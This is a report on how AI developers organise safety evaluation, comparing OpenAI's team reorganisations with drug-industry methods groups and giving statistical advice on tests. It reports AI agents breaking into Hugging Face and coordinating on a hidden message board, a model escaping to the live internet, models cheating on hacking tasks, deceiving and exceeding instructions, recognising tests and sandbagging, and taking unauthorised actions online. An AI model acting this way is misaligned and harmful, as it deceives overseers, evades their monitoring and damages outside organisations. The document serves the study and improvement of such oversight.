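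Anthropic has since adopted RSP 3.0, a new version of its policy, so the duties of the officer and the two teams may have changed. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's evaluations of how well its models could do AI research and whether they would scheme against their developers, including the effort it put into elicitation. But it urged Anthropic to restore commitments to pause that it had weakened in RSP 3.0, and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

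Both changes would leave less to individual judgement. When a policy doesn't say exactly when the company must stop, more depends on who interprets the evidence. But a precise limit only helps if the evaluation it applies to is sound. If the evaluation is poor, the decision would still rest on individual judgement, which would be harder to see.

### Google DeepMind's councils, and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, gives councils of senior staff a larger role. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes "assurance evaluations" run by people outside the model's development team. These evaluators kept their test questions secret from the developers, so the developers couldn't train the model to answer them. They shared only general findings with the developers. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and made the release decisions.

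This separation serves some of the same purpose as blinding in a drug trial, because it prevents developers from tuning the model to the test, deliberately or not. It can't show that the questions measure the right thing, and developers who see only general findings may have trouble spotting a bad question. An outside methodologist with access to the questions and the model's answers could check the questions' validity without revealing either to the developers.

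Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers the most dangerous abilities of its models. Under the February 2025 version, a model that sets off an early warning needs a response plan, which goes to "appropriate" governance bodies for approval. The framework lists the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In 2025, the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council.

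The September 2025 version added reviews of safety cases before some large internal deployments. Earlier reviews had concentrated on public release. OpenAI published its guidelines for training a year later.

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2024 that one part of their AGI Safety and Alignment team worked on alignment and how models work internally, while another worked on the Frontier Safety Framework and tests of dangerous abilities. The second part both designed evaluations and helped write the policy that relied on them. That should keep the tests relevant to the company's decisions, but it also means urgent questions about the next model compete with slower work on methods.

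xAI, which Elon Musk founded, has published less about its structure. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular risks. One of its conditions for deploying a model was a score on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure: the model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases. This is the kind of quantitative threshold that the Future of Life Institute asks for, but someone still has to explain why a model that lies 49% of the time is acceptable and one that lies 51% of the time is not.

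### The three larger developers compared

The table leaves out xAI. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it describes the procedures of 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests for dangerous abilities? | Several teams | Frontier Red Team | Staff outside the model's development team; a team for the most dangerous abilities |
| Who reviews the evidence? | Safety Advisory Group; before training, a dissenting author and senior reviewers | Alignment Stress-Testing team | Responsibility and Safety Council; other councils for some risks |
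| Who decides on release? | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsibility and Safety Council |
| Who else has a say? | Board committee, which can stop a release | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which see the evidence first | Google's Trust and Compliance Council, in some cases |
| Is there a team for evaluation methodology? | None named in either framework | Partly: Alignment Stress-Testing looks for flaws in evaluations | Partly: one team designs tests and works on the policy |

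All three companies have published more detail on the later rows of this table than on the first. Their policies identify who approves a release, but don't include headcounts or budgets for the teams that design and run the tests. The same figures are missing for the pharmaceutical industry, so nobody can compare the size of the two industries' teams. The policies also contain little about reporting lines, and outsiders often can't tell whom an evaluation team answers to. This matters because a team that answers to the head of safety may be freer to report bad news than one that answers to the manager whose model it is testing.

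It is harder still to find out how the rules work in practice. OpenAI's frameworks don't record how often the chief executive has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or how often staff have found a serious error in an evaluation that had already been used to make a decision. The board committee's two requests for delay became public because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit.

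## What happened when OpenAI moved its safety teams?

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI closed or reorganised five teams whose work related to safety. Within three months of the last changes, it paused training twice and cancelled a model. No other AI developer has tried so many arrangements in public, so OpenAI is a useful case for studying where in an organisation such staff should work. But so much else changed in the same months that it is hard to tell what difference the arrangements made.

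### Three teams that closed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote at the time that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Superalignment worked mainly on new alignment methods, so its staff were more like a drug company's chemists than its statisticians.

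The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for AGI. It ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. TNW, however, calls it the successor to Superalignment, which was a research team. Sam Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. In early 2026, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", a post Achiam has since left. Closing a team like this may reflect a company's priorities, but it doesn't remove anyone who was measuring what models do.

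| Team | Dates | Main work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling very capable AI | Dissolved it after its leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advice on preparing for AGI | Closed it when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Moved its staff to other teams |
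| Safety Systems | Merged in July 2026 | Aligning models and testing them for dangerous abilities | Put it under a joint head of research and safety |
| Preparedness | Changed in July 2026 | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | Divided the work by subject; denies disbanding the team |

Superalignment lasted about ten months and Mission Alignment about 16, while a new method at a drug company may need a three- to five-year plan. AI developers can't always wait that long, since they may need a test for a new model within weeks. But some problems recur with every model, such as models recognising that they are being tested, and a team has to last through several models to make progress on them. Two of the three teams also ended when their leaders left, an extreme case of the dependence on a few people that worries drug companies.

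### The merger of research and safety

In July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had led OpenAI's Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. His work had included aligning models, designing rewards based on explicit rules, and evaluating dangerous abilities. Wired also reported that OpenAI had put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems.

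Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the change in a staff memo quoted by TNW. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. If a model learns during training to hide its mistakes, a safety researcher working with the training team can change the reward that encourages this. A researcher who first sees the finished model can only object or ask for repairs close to the launch date.

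Critics reply that safety staff have less power to delay a product when they report within research. If the research team has promised a model for October and the safety team wants another month, Glaese is responsible for both. A separate head of safety could take the disagreement directly to the chief executive, but one who reports to Glaese has to persuade Glaese first.

The example of drug companies gives some support to each side. Devenport and colleagues agree with Chen that methodologists should work closely with project teams from the start, but also want them to stay outside the department whose drug they are helping to test. OpenAI's safety staff can't cite the demands of a regulator that must approve the model, as methodologists at a drug company can, so it matters more whom they report to.

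The two arguments are compatible, because the merger could give safety staff more influence over hundreds of small choices during training and less over the decision to release a model.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity.

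OpenAI disputed this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW had repeated it without asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted it should have asked.

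The two sides agree on most of the facts. OpenAI had divided the work by subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, had moved to a narrower role studying AI that improves itself. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people who work on different risks under different leaders still form a team.

OpenAI's account has some merit. Jain could coordinate the leaders, and the arrangement was not entirely new, since a spokesperson had said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. TNW adds that a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored, and that assessors who sit with the engineers may understand the models better.

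The Financial Times's account also has some support. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 gave the Head of Preparedness a formal right to propose changes to the framework, but the company's August statement didn't name anyone in that post. TNW concluded that no single team could now see the whole picture. TNW went too far in suggesting that the old team had decided when a model reached a critical threshold. OpenAI's rules gave that decision to the Safety Advisory Group, and the change mostly affected the people who supplied the group's evidence.

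Neither account explains who now looks for problems that affect several kinds of evaluation. In the UK's hacking tests, for example, results improved when the models were allowed more text, and the same could be true of some biology tests. In a single team, the biology staff would probably hear about this at the next meeting, but separate teams need someone to pass it on. Jain could do this, but would have to fit it around running the department. In a drug company, the methods group would normally do it. Without such a group, even a united team could be too busy testing the next model to compare its methods. OpenAI might lose little by dividing Preparedness if it had a methods group.

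### Two pauses in training

The first chance to test the merged structure came within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would test the model more, slow its development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

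On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, staff strengthened the research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and expanded model monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

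OpenAI gave two main reasons for the pause: the July incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the new evidence about Astra. It said the security work had caused long delays to research, and estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is much less than the 20% it had promised Superalignment, which was a share of the whole company's computing power. If the monitored models used a tenth of the company's total, monitoring them would take 2% of it.

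The August changes also gave research staff a direct role in stopping work. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The second pause came after a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The model was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that blocks internet addresses. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI took about two hours longer to stop the job than the new rule allowed.

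IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring worked. After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked the system again. It resumed on 1 October.

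These pauses are evidence that the merged structure can interrupt research. In September, OpenAI stopped work on other models as well as the faulty run. But both pauses followed obvious security problems, and critics of the merger worried more about whether safety staff could delay a product the company wanted to sell.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without asking for further directions.

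These faults were especially serious in this model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Someone who leaves a model to work alone for hours has less chance to notice when it exceeds its instructions or gives a false account of what it did.

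This is better evidence against the critics than either pause. OpenAI had a nearly finished product and a planned release month, but abandoned the release because of how the model behaved in tests. The head of safety, who worked inside the merged structure, explained the decision publicly. If the merger had left safety staff with no influence over products, OpenAI would probably have released the model, perhaps with a warning and extra monitoring.

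The commercial sacrifice was smaller than it might seem, though, because customers already had something new. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Cancelling a model would have been much harder if OpenAI had lacked other models to sell while a competitor moved ahead.

The case gives less support to Chen's claim that integration lets safety staff act earlier. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release, which is what one would expect from a final check. In August, the company had said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. Those changes may have come too late for this model or not worked well enough.

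### Would OpenAI have stopped anyway?

The pauses and the cancellation show that OpenAI could still stop work after the merger, but it had several other reasons to stop, so the merger may not have been the cause.

One possible reason for the pause was OpenAI's own framework, which Fortune reported committed the company to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" threshold. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee also existed before the merger, and either could have pressed for a delay. Outside pressure was growing too. Democrats in the House of Representatives had demanded answers about rogue AI agents, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A separate safety department might have paused training just as quickly, or sooner.

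OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Glaese, the head of the merged department, defended the new safety requirements to reporters, according to eWeek. That is some evidence that Glaese did not obstruct the pause, but not that Glaese or the safety staff started it.

Comparing this with the old structure doesn't help much either. On 27 June, before the merger, OpenAI's responders advised against stopping the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face incident. The company was far more cautious in August, but by then it knew that the models could break into another company's systems, which the June responders had not known.

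A pause after a serious incident is weak evidence that the safety staff kept their influence after the merger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the merger weakened them. After such an incident, weakened staff might get a pause 80% of the time, and staff with their old influence 95% of the time. Seeing a pause would then lower the observer's estimate only to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%.

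A borderline case would be more informative. If weakened staff could stop a doubtful product 20% of the time and staff who hadn't been weakened could stop it 60% of the time, seeing it stopped would lower the chance that staff had been weakened from 50% to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.60), or 25%. GPT-6.1 Astra probably lies between a borderline case and a clear one, because "didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a close decision but "high levels of deception" does not.

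The number of pauses is also a poor measure of how much influence safety staff have. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Fewer pauses could therefore reflect either safer models or safety staff who are easy to ignore.

Outsiders also see mainly the occasions when OpenAI stopped, while the critics' prediction is about the times when safety staff ask for a delay and don't get one. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without updating its framework, but nobody outside the company knows whether safety staff objected. OpenAI could help by publishing how often safety staff asked for a delay before and after July 2026, and how often they got one. European regulators allowed a similar count of their advice on adaptive trials, which didn't name the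 companies or drugs.

Even that count would not include objections that staff were afraid to make. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said their contact with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reported. They also said the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, colleagues who can't tell which contacts are allowed could become more cautious.

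## What work would a methods group do at an AI developer?

Changing whom evaluators report to, as OpenAI's reorganisations did, does not fix a flawed evaluation. Many flaws recur across subjects. In both biology and hacking tests, there may be too few questions, the answers may have leaked, or the model may recognise that it is being tested. A methods group could work on such a problem once and share the solution, as Rufibach's coalition did for side effects.

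The nearest thing to a common manual is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which ten public bodies completed in July 2026. It offers advice rather than experimental evidence and is written for outside testers who use automatically graded tests, but most of it applies equally well inside a company.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

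A developer may want to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. A multiple-choice virology test is easy to grade, but it measures knowledge, and the difficult part may be the laboratory work. A high score would then overstate the danger, while a low score could understate it if the model does badly on such tests but is good at spotting why an experiment failed.

Even a realistic test can be flawed in its details. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation. Someone has to find out whether those tasks are impossible or just very hard. If they are impossible, a perfect model would score only 78%, but if they are just very hard, they are the best tasks for detecting a new level of ability.

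OpenAI's grading program for ExploitGym also checked only whether a model had the right answer, not how the model got it. Many of the AI agents involved in the incident had got their answers by cheating, so the raw score could count a cheat as a skilled attack. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by more than half when reviewers removed successes achieved by cheating.

Developers often use a second AI model as the grader, and its mistakes matter most when success is rare. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. A model that really succeeds 10% of the time will appear to succeed 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18.5% of the time. The network recommends comparing AI graders with human ones on a representative sample. Once staff know the two error rates, they can calculate the true rate of 10% from the apparent rate of 18.5%.

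### How uncertain is a score?

Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way.

But test questions often come in groups, such as five questions about the same experiment. A model that understands the experiment will tend to get all five right, so the fifth answer adds less information than the first. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by

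1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups.

With groups of five questions and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The margin of error grows by a factor of √3, to about 9.6 points, and the 200 questions give only about as much precision as 67 independent ones.

If the developer's rules require stronger safeguards at a score of 88%, the first margin gives a range of 74.5% to 85.5%, which is entirely below the threshold. The second gives a range of 70.4% to 89.6%, so the model might have reached the threshold.

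Asking the same 200 questions ten times is useful for measuring how much the model's answers vary between attempts, but it does not solve this problem, because the test still contains only 40 groups of questions. A methods group could build the correction into the company's testing software, so that a biologist would only have to mark which questions belong together.

Scores can also change with the harness, the software that runs the test. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes people who investigated one inconsistency at length before concluding that different harnesses had caused it. A margin of error based on the number of questions would not have revealed this cause.

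### What can 3,000 attempts without a failure show?

People who test alignment often need to know how rarely a model misbehaves. Suppose they give it 3,000 independent opportunities to misbehave and it never does. If its true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is an example of the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* attempts without a failure.

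Even if this limit is right, it may not be low enough. A model that carries out ten million tasks a day could still misbehave in up to 10,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need three million attempts without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the attempts represent real use. Suppose all 3,000 are short conversations, but 1% of real use consists of long tasks in which the model works alone. If it misbehaves in a fifth of those tasks, its overall rate is at least 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 500, which is twice the calculated limit. Testing another 3,000 short conversations would lower the calculated limit to 1 in 2,000, but the true rate would stay the same.

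Deliberate misuse is even harder to represent. Someone who finds one request that gets past the safeguards can keep using it, so a random sample of ordinary requests gives little idea of how often an attacker would succeed. And if the model can detect the tests, the limit applies only to its behaviour when it detects one.

A methods group can't remove these problems with a better formula, but it can ask what kind of use the test is meant to represent and refuse to report "below 1 in 1,000" if nobody can answer.

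### Weak elicitation and leaked answers

In the UK hacking tests described in the first section, results were still improving at the largest text limit, so the scores are only lower bounds on the model's ability. A methods group could require teams to report scores from tests like these as lower bounds unless they can show that more effort no longer improves the results.

Testing many sets of instructions and reporting the best score can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a team tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 80% with every set. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will reach about 90% by luck. Testers should therefore choose the instructions using some questions and report the score on others. The International Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.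 It suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, using 70–80% of the total for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

Scoring on only a quarter of the questions makes the result less precise. With 200 questions, a quarter is 50, and the margin of error around a score of 80% grows from 5.5 points to about 11, even if the questions are independent. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a team with few questions might do better to tune on fewer of them. Choosing the split for a particular test is ordinary work for a statistician, who would also keep questions about the same experiment on the same side of the split.

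Contamination means a model has seen the test questions, or very similar ones, before the test. Suppose a model would get 75% of unseen questions right, but 40 of a test's 200 questions were in its training data and it answers all 40 correctly. It gets 40 + 0.75 × 160 = 160 right, or 80%. Contamination overstates the danger in a hacking test, but it can make a model look safer than it is in a test of good behaviour, if the model has learned the expected answers.

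*PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, notes that recent system cards from the largest developers include very little information about whether test data overlap with training data. Keeping questions private reduces the risk of overlap but doesn't remove it. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Somebody has to track which questions have leaked, retire them and commission new ones.

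This maintenance is easy to neglect. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build safety tests, found that they often don't know whether anyone uses their tests and so have little incentive to maintain them. The field also has no agreed rules for when to revise or retire a test. A developer's methods group would at least know which tests its own company relies on.

### Models that recognise tests

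GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising an alignment test in about half the samples of one evaluation, as the first section described. Some models may also hide what they can do. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the latest International AI Safety Report cites evidence that models are beginning to underperform in safety tests.

Testers can search a model's recorded reasoning for remarks about being in a test, and the network recommends reporting any they find. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no remarks doesn't prove that the model didn't recognise the test.

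A methods group could run the same test in several versions. If a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when the scenario looks artificial and in 6% when staff have made it more realistic, the 2% figure clearly understates how often the model misbehaves in real use. The 6% figure may also be too low, since the more realistic version could still contain clues that it is a test. Nobody yet knows how to adjust for this, so the most a methods group can do for now is stop colleagues from quoting the 2% as the rate in real use.

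Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as simulated. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, it had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, and for most of each run they treated the outside systems they reached as part of the exercise.

### Who owns the test environment?

Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but they did so through an internet connection that should not have been there, without escaping the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environment. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI disclosed its own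 incident.

At OpenAI, the people who handled one warning did not always know about the others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the June responders had traced the suspicious activity to an improvised message board the agents shared. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed. The repair happened to clear the board, but the agents soon set up a new one.

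A single owner for each test environment might have connected these reports. Before a test, the owner would confirm what the models can reach. The owner would also receive every warning about the environment and have the authority to stop the test. If an outside company supplies the environment, the contract should specify which side checks the connections. This job suits a security engineer better than a statistician, because the owner has to be available at short notice and understand how a model might get out.

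A leaky environment also ruins the measurement, which gives the methods group a different reason to care. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but shared discoveries, so their attempts were not independent. A margin of error calculated as if they were would be far too small. The methods group could therefore refuse a result until the owner confirms that the environment worked as planned.

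A methods group could also help search test records for incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company later found a fourth, which its AI-based search had missed, and that it found no more after widening the search to 481 million transcripts. The size of a search doesn't show how much it misses. To estimate that, a methodologist might hide 50 invented incidents among the records and count how many the search finds. If it finds 45, it probably misses about one in ten incidents of that kind, though real incidents may be harder to spot than invented ones.

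An owner won't prevent every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. That environment was apparently set up as intended. Internet access makes a test more realistic, and someone has to decide whether the extra realism is worth the risk.

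In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, after a longer review, it judged that the models had also been misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The first explanation would lead a company to fix its test environments and the second to change how it trains its models, so the analysis of an incident needs as much care as the evaluation itself.

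### Experiments with people

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. It is the AI evaluation most like a drug trial, because researchers usually decide at random who gets the model.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. They grouped the problems raised in the interviews into nine kinds and rated how specific each was to AI. Recruiting suitable participants and choosing good measures are familiar problems in other fields, and the usual remedies mostly work. The only problem to receive the highest rating was that the model may change during the study. A drug company gives its last patient the same compound as its first, but an AI company may update a model or its safety filters halfway through.

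Control groups are another difficulty, because people who are supposed to work without AI can often get it elsewhere. Suppose a model raises the share of people who complete a task from 30% to 50%. If a quarter of the control group uses a similar model, the group's rate rises to 35%, and the measured benefit falls from 20 points to 15. The researchers would then need nearly 80% more participants to have the same chance of detecting it.

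Many studies are already too small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the interviewees had a median of 110 participants. If a study had 55 people in each group and 30% succeeded without AI, the model would have to raise the success rate to about 56% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study could miss a smaller increase, which in biology could still be very dangerous.

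The interviews are good evidence of what researchers find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they approached. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, which Paskov and colleagues attribute to companies' limits on what staff can disclose. AI developers may have solved some of these problems without disclosing it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines that address many of the same difficulties. For example, researchers should keep the model version fixed, check whether people in the control group are using AI, and say which people and tasks the results apply to. The guidelines have four levels of transparency, from disclosing what the researchers did to having others repeat the work, and researchers should make stronger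 claims only if others can verify more of the study.

Kelly and colleagues also found that organisations use the word "uplift" differently. In a RAND paper it covers any improvement in human performance from AI, while the UK institute uses it for harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. A methods group could at least make sure everyone in its own company means the same thing by it.

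A methods group would need to take care with the guideline from Kelly and colleagues that sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, a study would need about 70% more participants. A strict threshold protects patients from useless drugs in a drug trial, but it makes a real danger easier to miss in a study of dangerous uplift, where the developer may welcome a finding of no effect.

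The confidence intervals that the guidelines also call for are more helpful here. Suppose two groups of 55 people attempt a task, and 30% succeed without AI while 35% succeed with it. The increase is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. "No significant effect" would be correct, but the model might still have raised success by more than 20 points. A methods group should make sure that the people deciding on release see that possibility as well as the non-significant result.

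### Writing the plan before the test

Carro and colleagues want evaluators to set their goals, design the test, write a plan and register it before running anything. Regulators expect this kind of pre-specification in drug trials. Under Carro and colleagues' protocol, evaluators can change the plan later but have to record what they changed and why.

Carro and colleagues write that system cards contain little information about why a developer chose the reported tests, or whether it ran others that it left out. They compare this with the way some drug companies once hid evidence of side effects.

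Evaluators can register their elicitation procedure in advance, even if they have to experiment to find the exact instructions that work. They can specify which questions they will use for tuning, how much computing power they will spend and when they will stop, and keep the final questions untouched until then. The International Network describes a stricter version of pre-registration, in which staff draft the report of the results before they start work with the model, so they have to decide beforehand what they would conclude from a high score and from a low one.

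Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, which suggests that people can use it for many kinds of test, but not that it makes the results more accurate. They think it will be most useful to small and medium-sized teams without established procedures. Frontier developers already have procedures, so they might gain more from the register than from the step-by-step guide. If the methods group kept the register, a reviewer could ask the group what a team had planned to test and compare that with what the team reported.

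### What have experts and public institutes agreed?

A methods group could base some of its standards on existing work. The *Evals-consensus* project uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. David Manheim, head of methodology at a group called AI Evaluation Consensus, discussed the work in the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a literature review that collected recommended practices for a Delphi study, probably the *Evals-consensus* one.

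This is probably also the source of a reported agreement on 27 of 32 proposed practices. If so, experts disagree less about good practice than published evaluations might suggest. But agreement doesn't prove that a practice works. For years, drug statisticians agreed on ways of reporting side effects that understated the risk.

Public institutes are also working on methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers from three members of the network. Singapore's institute considers how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while holding back dangerous details. The French institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.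 A methods group could start with the same questions, because a test that can't change a decision may not be worth running.

The network's joint guidance leaves out much of what frontier developers most need. It does not cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret the results. It also excludes uplift studies and tests of safeguards, AI agents and how models tend to behave. The network plans to cover agents next, but developers already have to test them and will need their own methods in the meantime.

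### What belongs with the specialists?

A methods group that tried to run every evaluation would need experts in every subject and would soon become another testing department. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a 2024 industry paper, says that specialist knowledge should guide the design of a safety test and the interpretation of its results. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed mostly followed this advice. Of the 16 research teams, 12 included experts in the subject, while only half included social scientists.

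A sensible division would give the methods group whatever is the same in every subject.

| Problem | Methods group | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Asks what decision the score will inform and checks the grading | Judge whether the tasks resemble the real danger |
| Uncertainty | Calculates sample sizes and margins of error | Identify questions that depend on the same knowledge |
| Elicitation | Keeps tuning and final questions apart | Find the tools and instructions that bring out the model's best work |
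| Contamination | Tracks leaked questions and decides when to retire a test | Write new questions |
| Test recognition | Compares versions of a test and sets rules for reporting | Alignment researchers build realistic scenarios and interpret the model's reasoning |
| Test environments | Checks that a run was valid before anyone uses the result | Security engineers own the environment and can stop the test |
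| Uplift studies | Plans random assignment, control groups and analysis | Choose the tasks, judge the results and keep the experiment safe |

Statisticians and subject experts would still have to work together on most of these jobs. For example, a statistician would need a biologist to tell whether five biology questions test five skills or one, and the biologist may not realise that the difference could triple the variance.

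If every team shares the same testing software, a mistake in it affects every result, and nobody sees the conflicting scores that led to the discovery in IBM's example. The methods group should have someone repeat a few important evaluations each year with separately written software. This takes time and computing power and may find nothing in most years, so a team preparing the next release would probably leave it out.

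## Where does the pharmaceutical model fit AI developers badly?

Drug companies and AI developers differ in the scope of the work, secrecy, pace, automation, the product, and the purpose of testing it. This order is a judgement and runs from least to most damaging to the analogy. Scope and secrecy limit how much an AI developer can copy, while pace and automation change when the work has to happen and who does it. Product and purpose matter most because a drug trial relies on the tested drug being the same as the one on sale and on the company having good reason to want precise results, and an AI developer can't count on either.

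### Scope

Staff who invent alignment methods are closer to a drug company's chemists than to its statisticians. A methods group should leave the invention of training methods to others, because it would otherwise be judging whether its own methods had worked.

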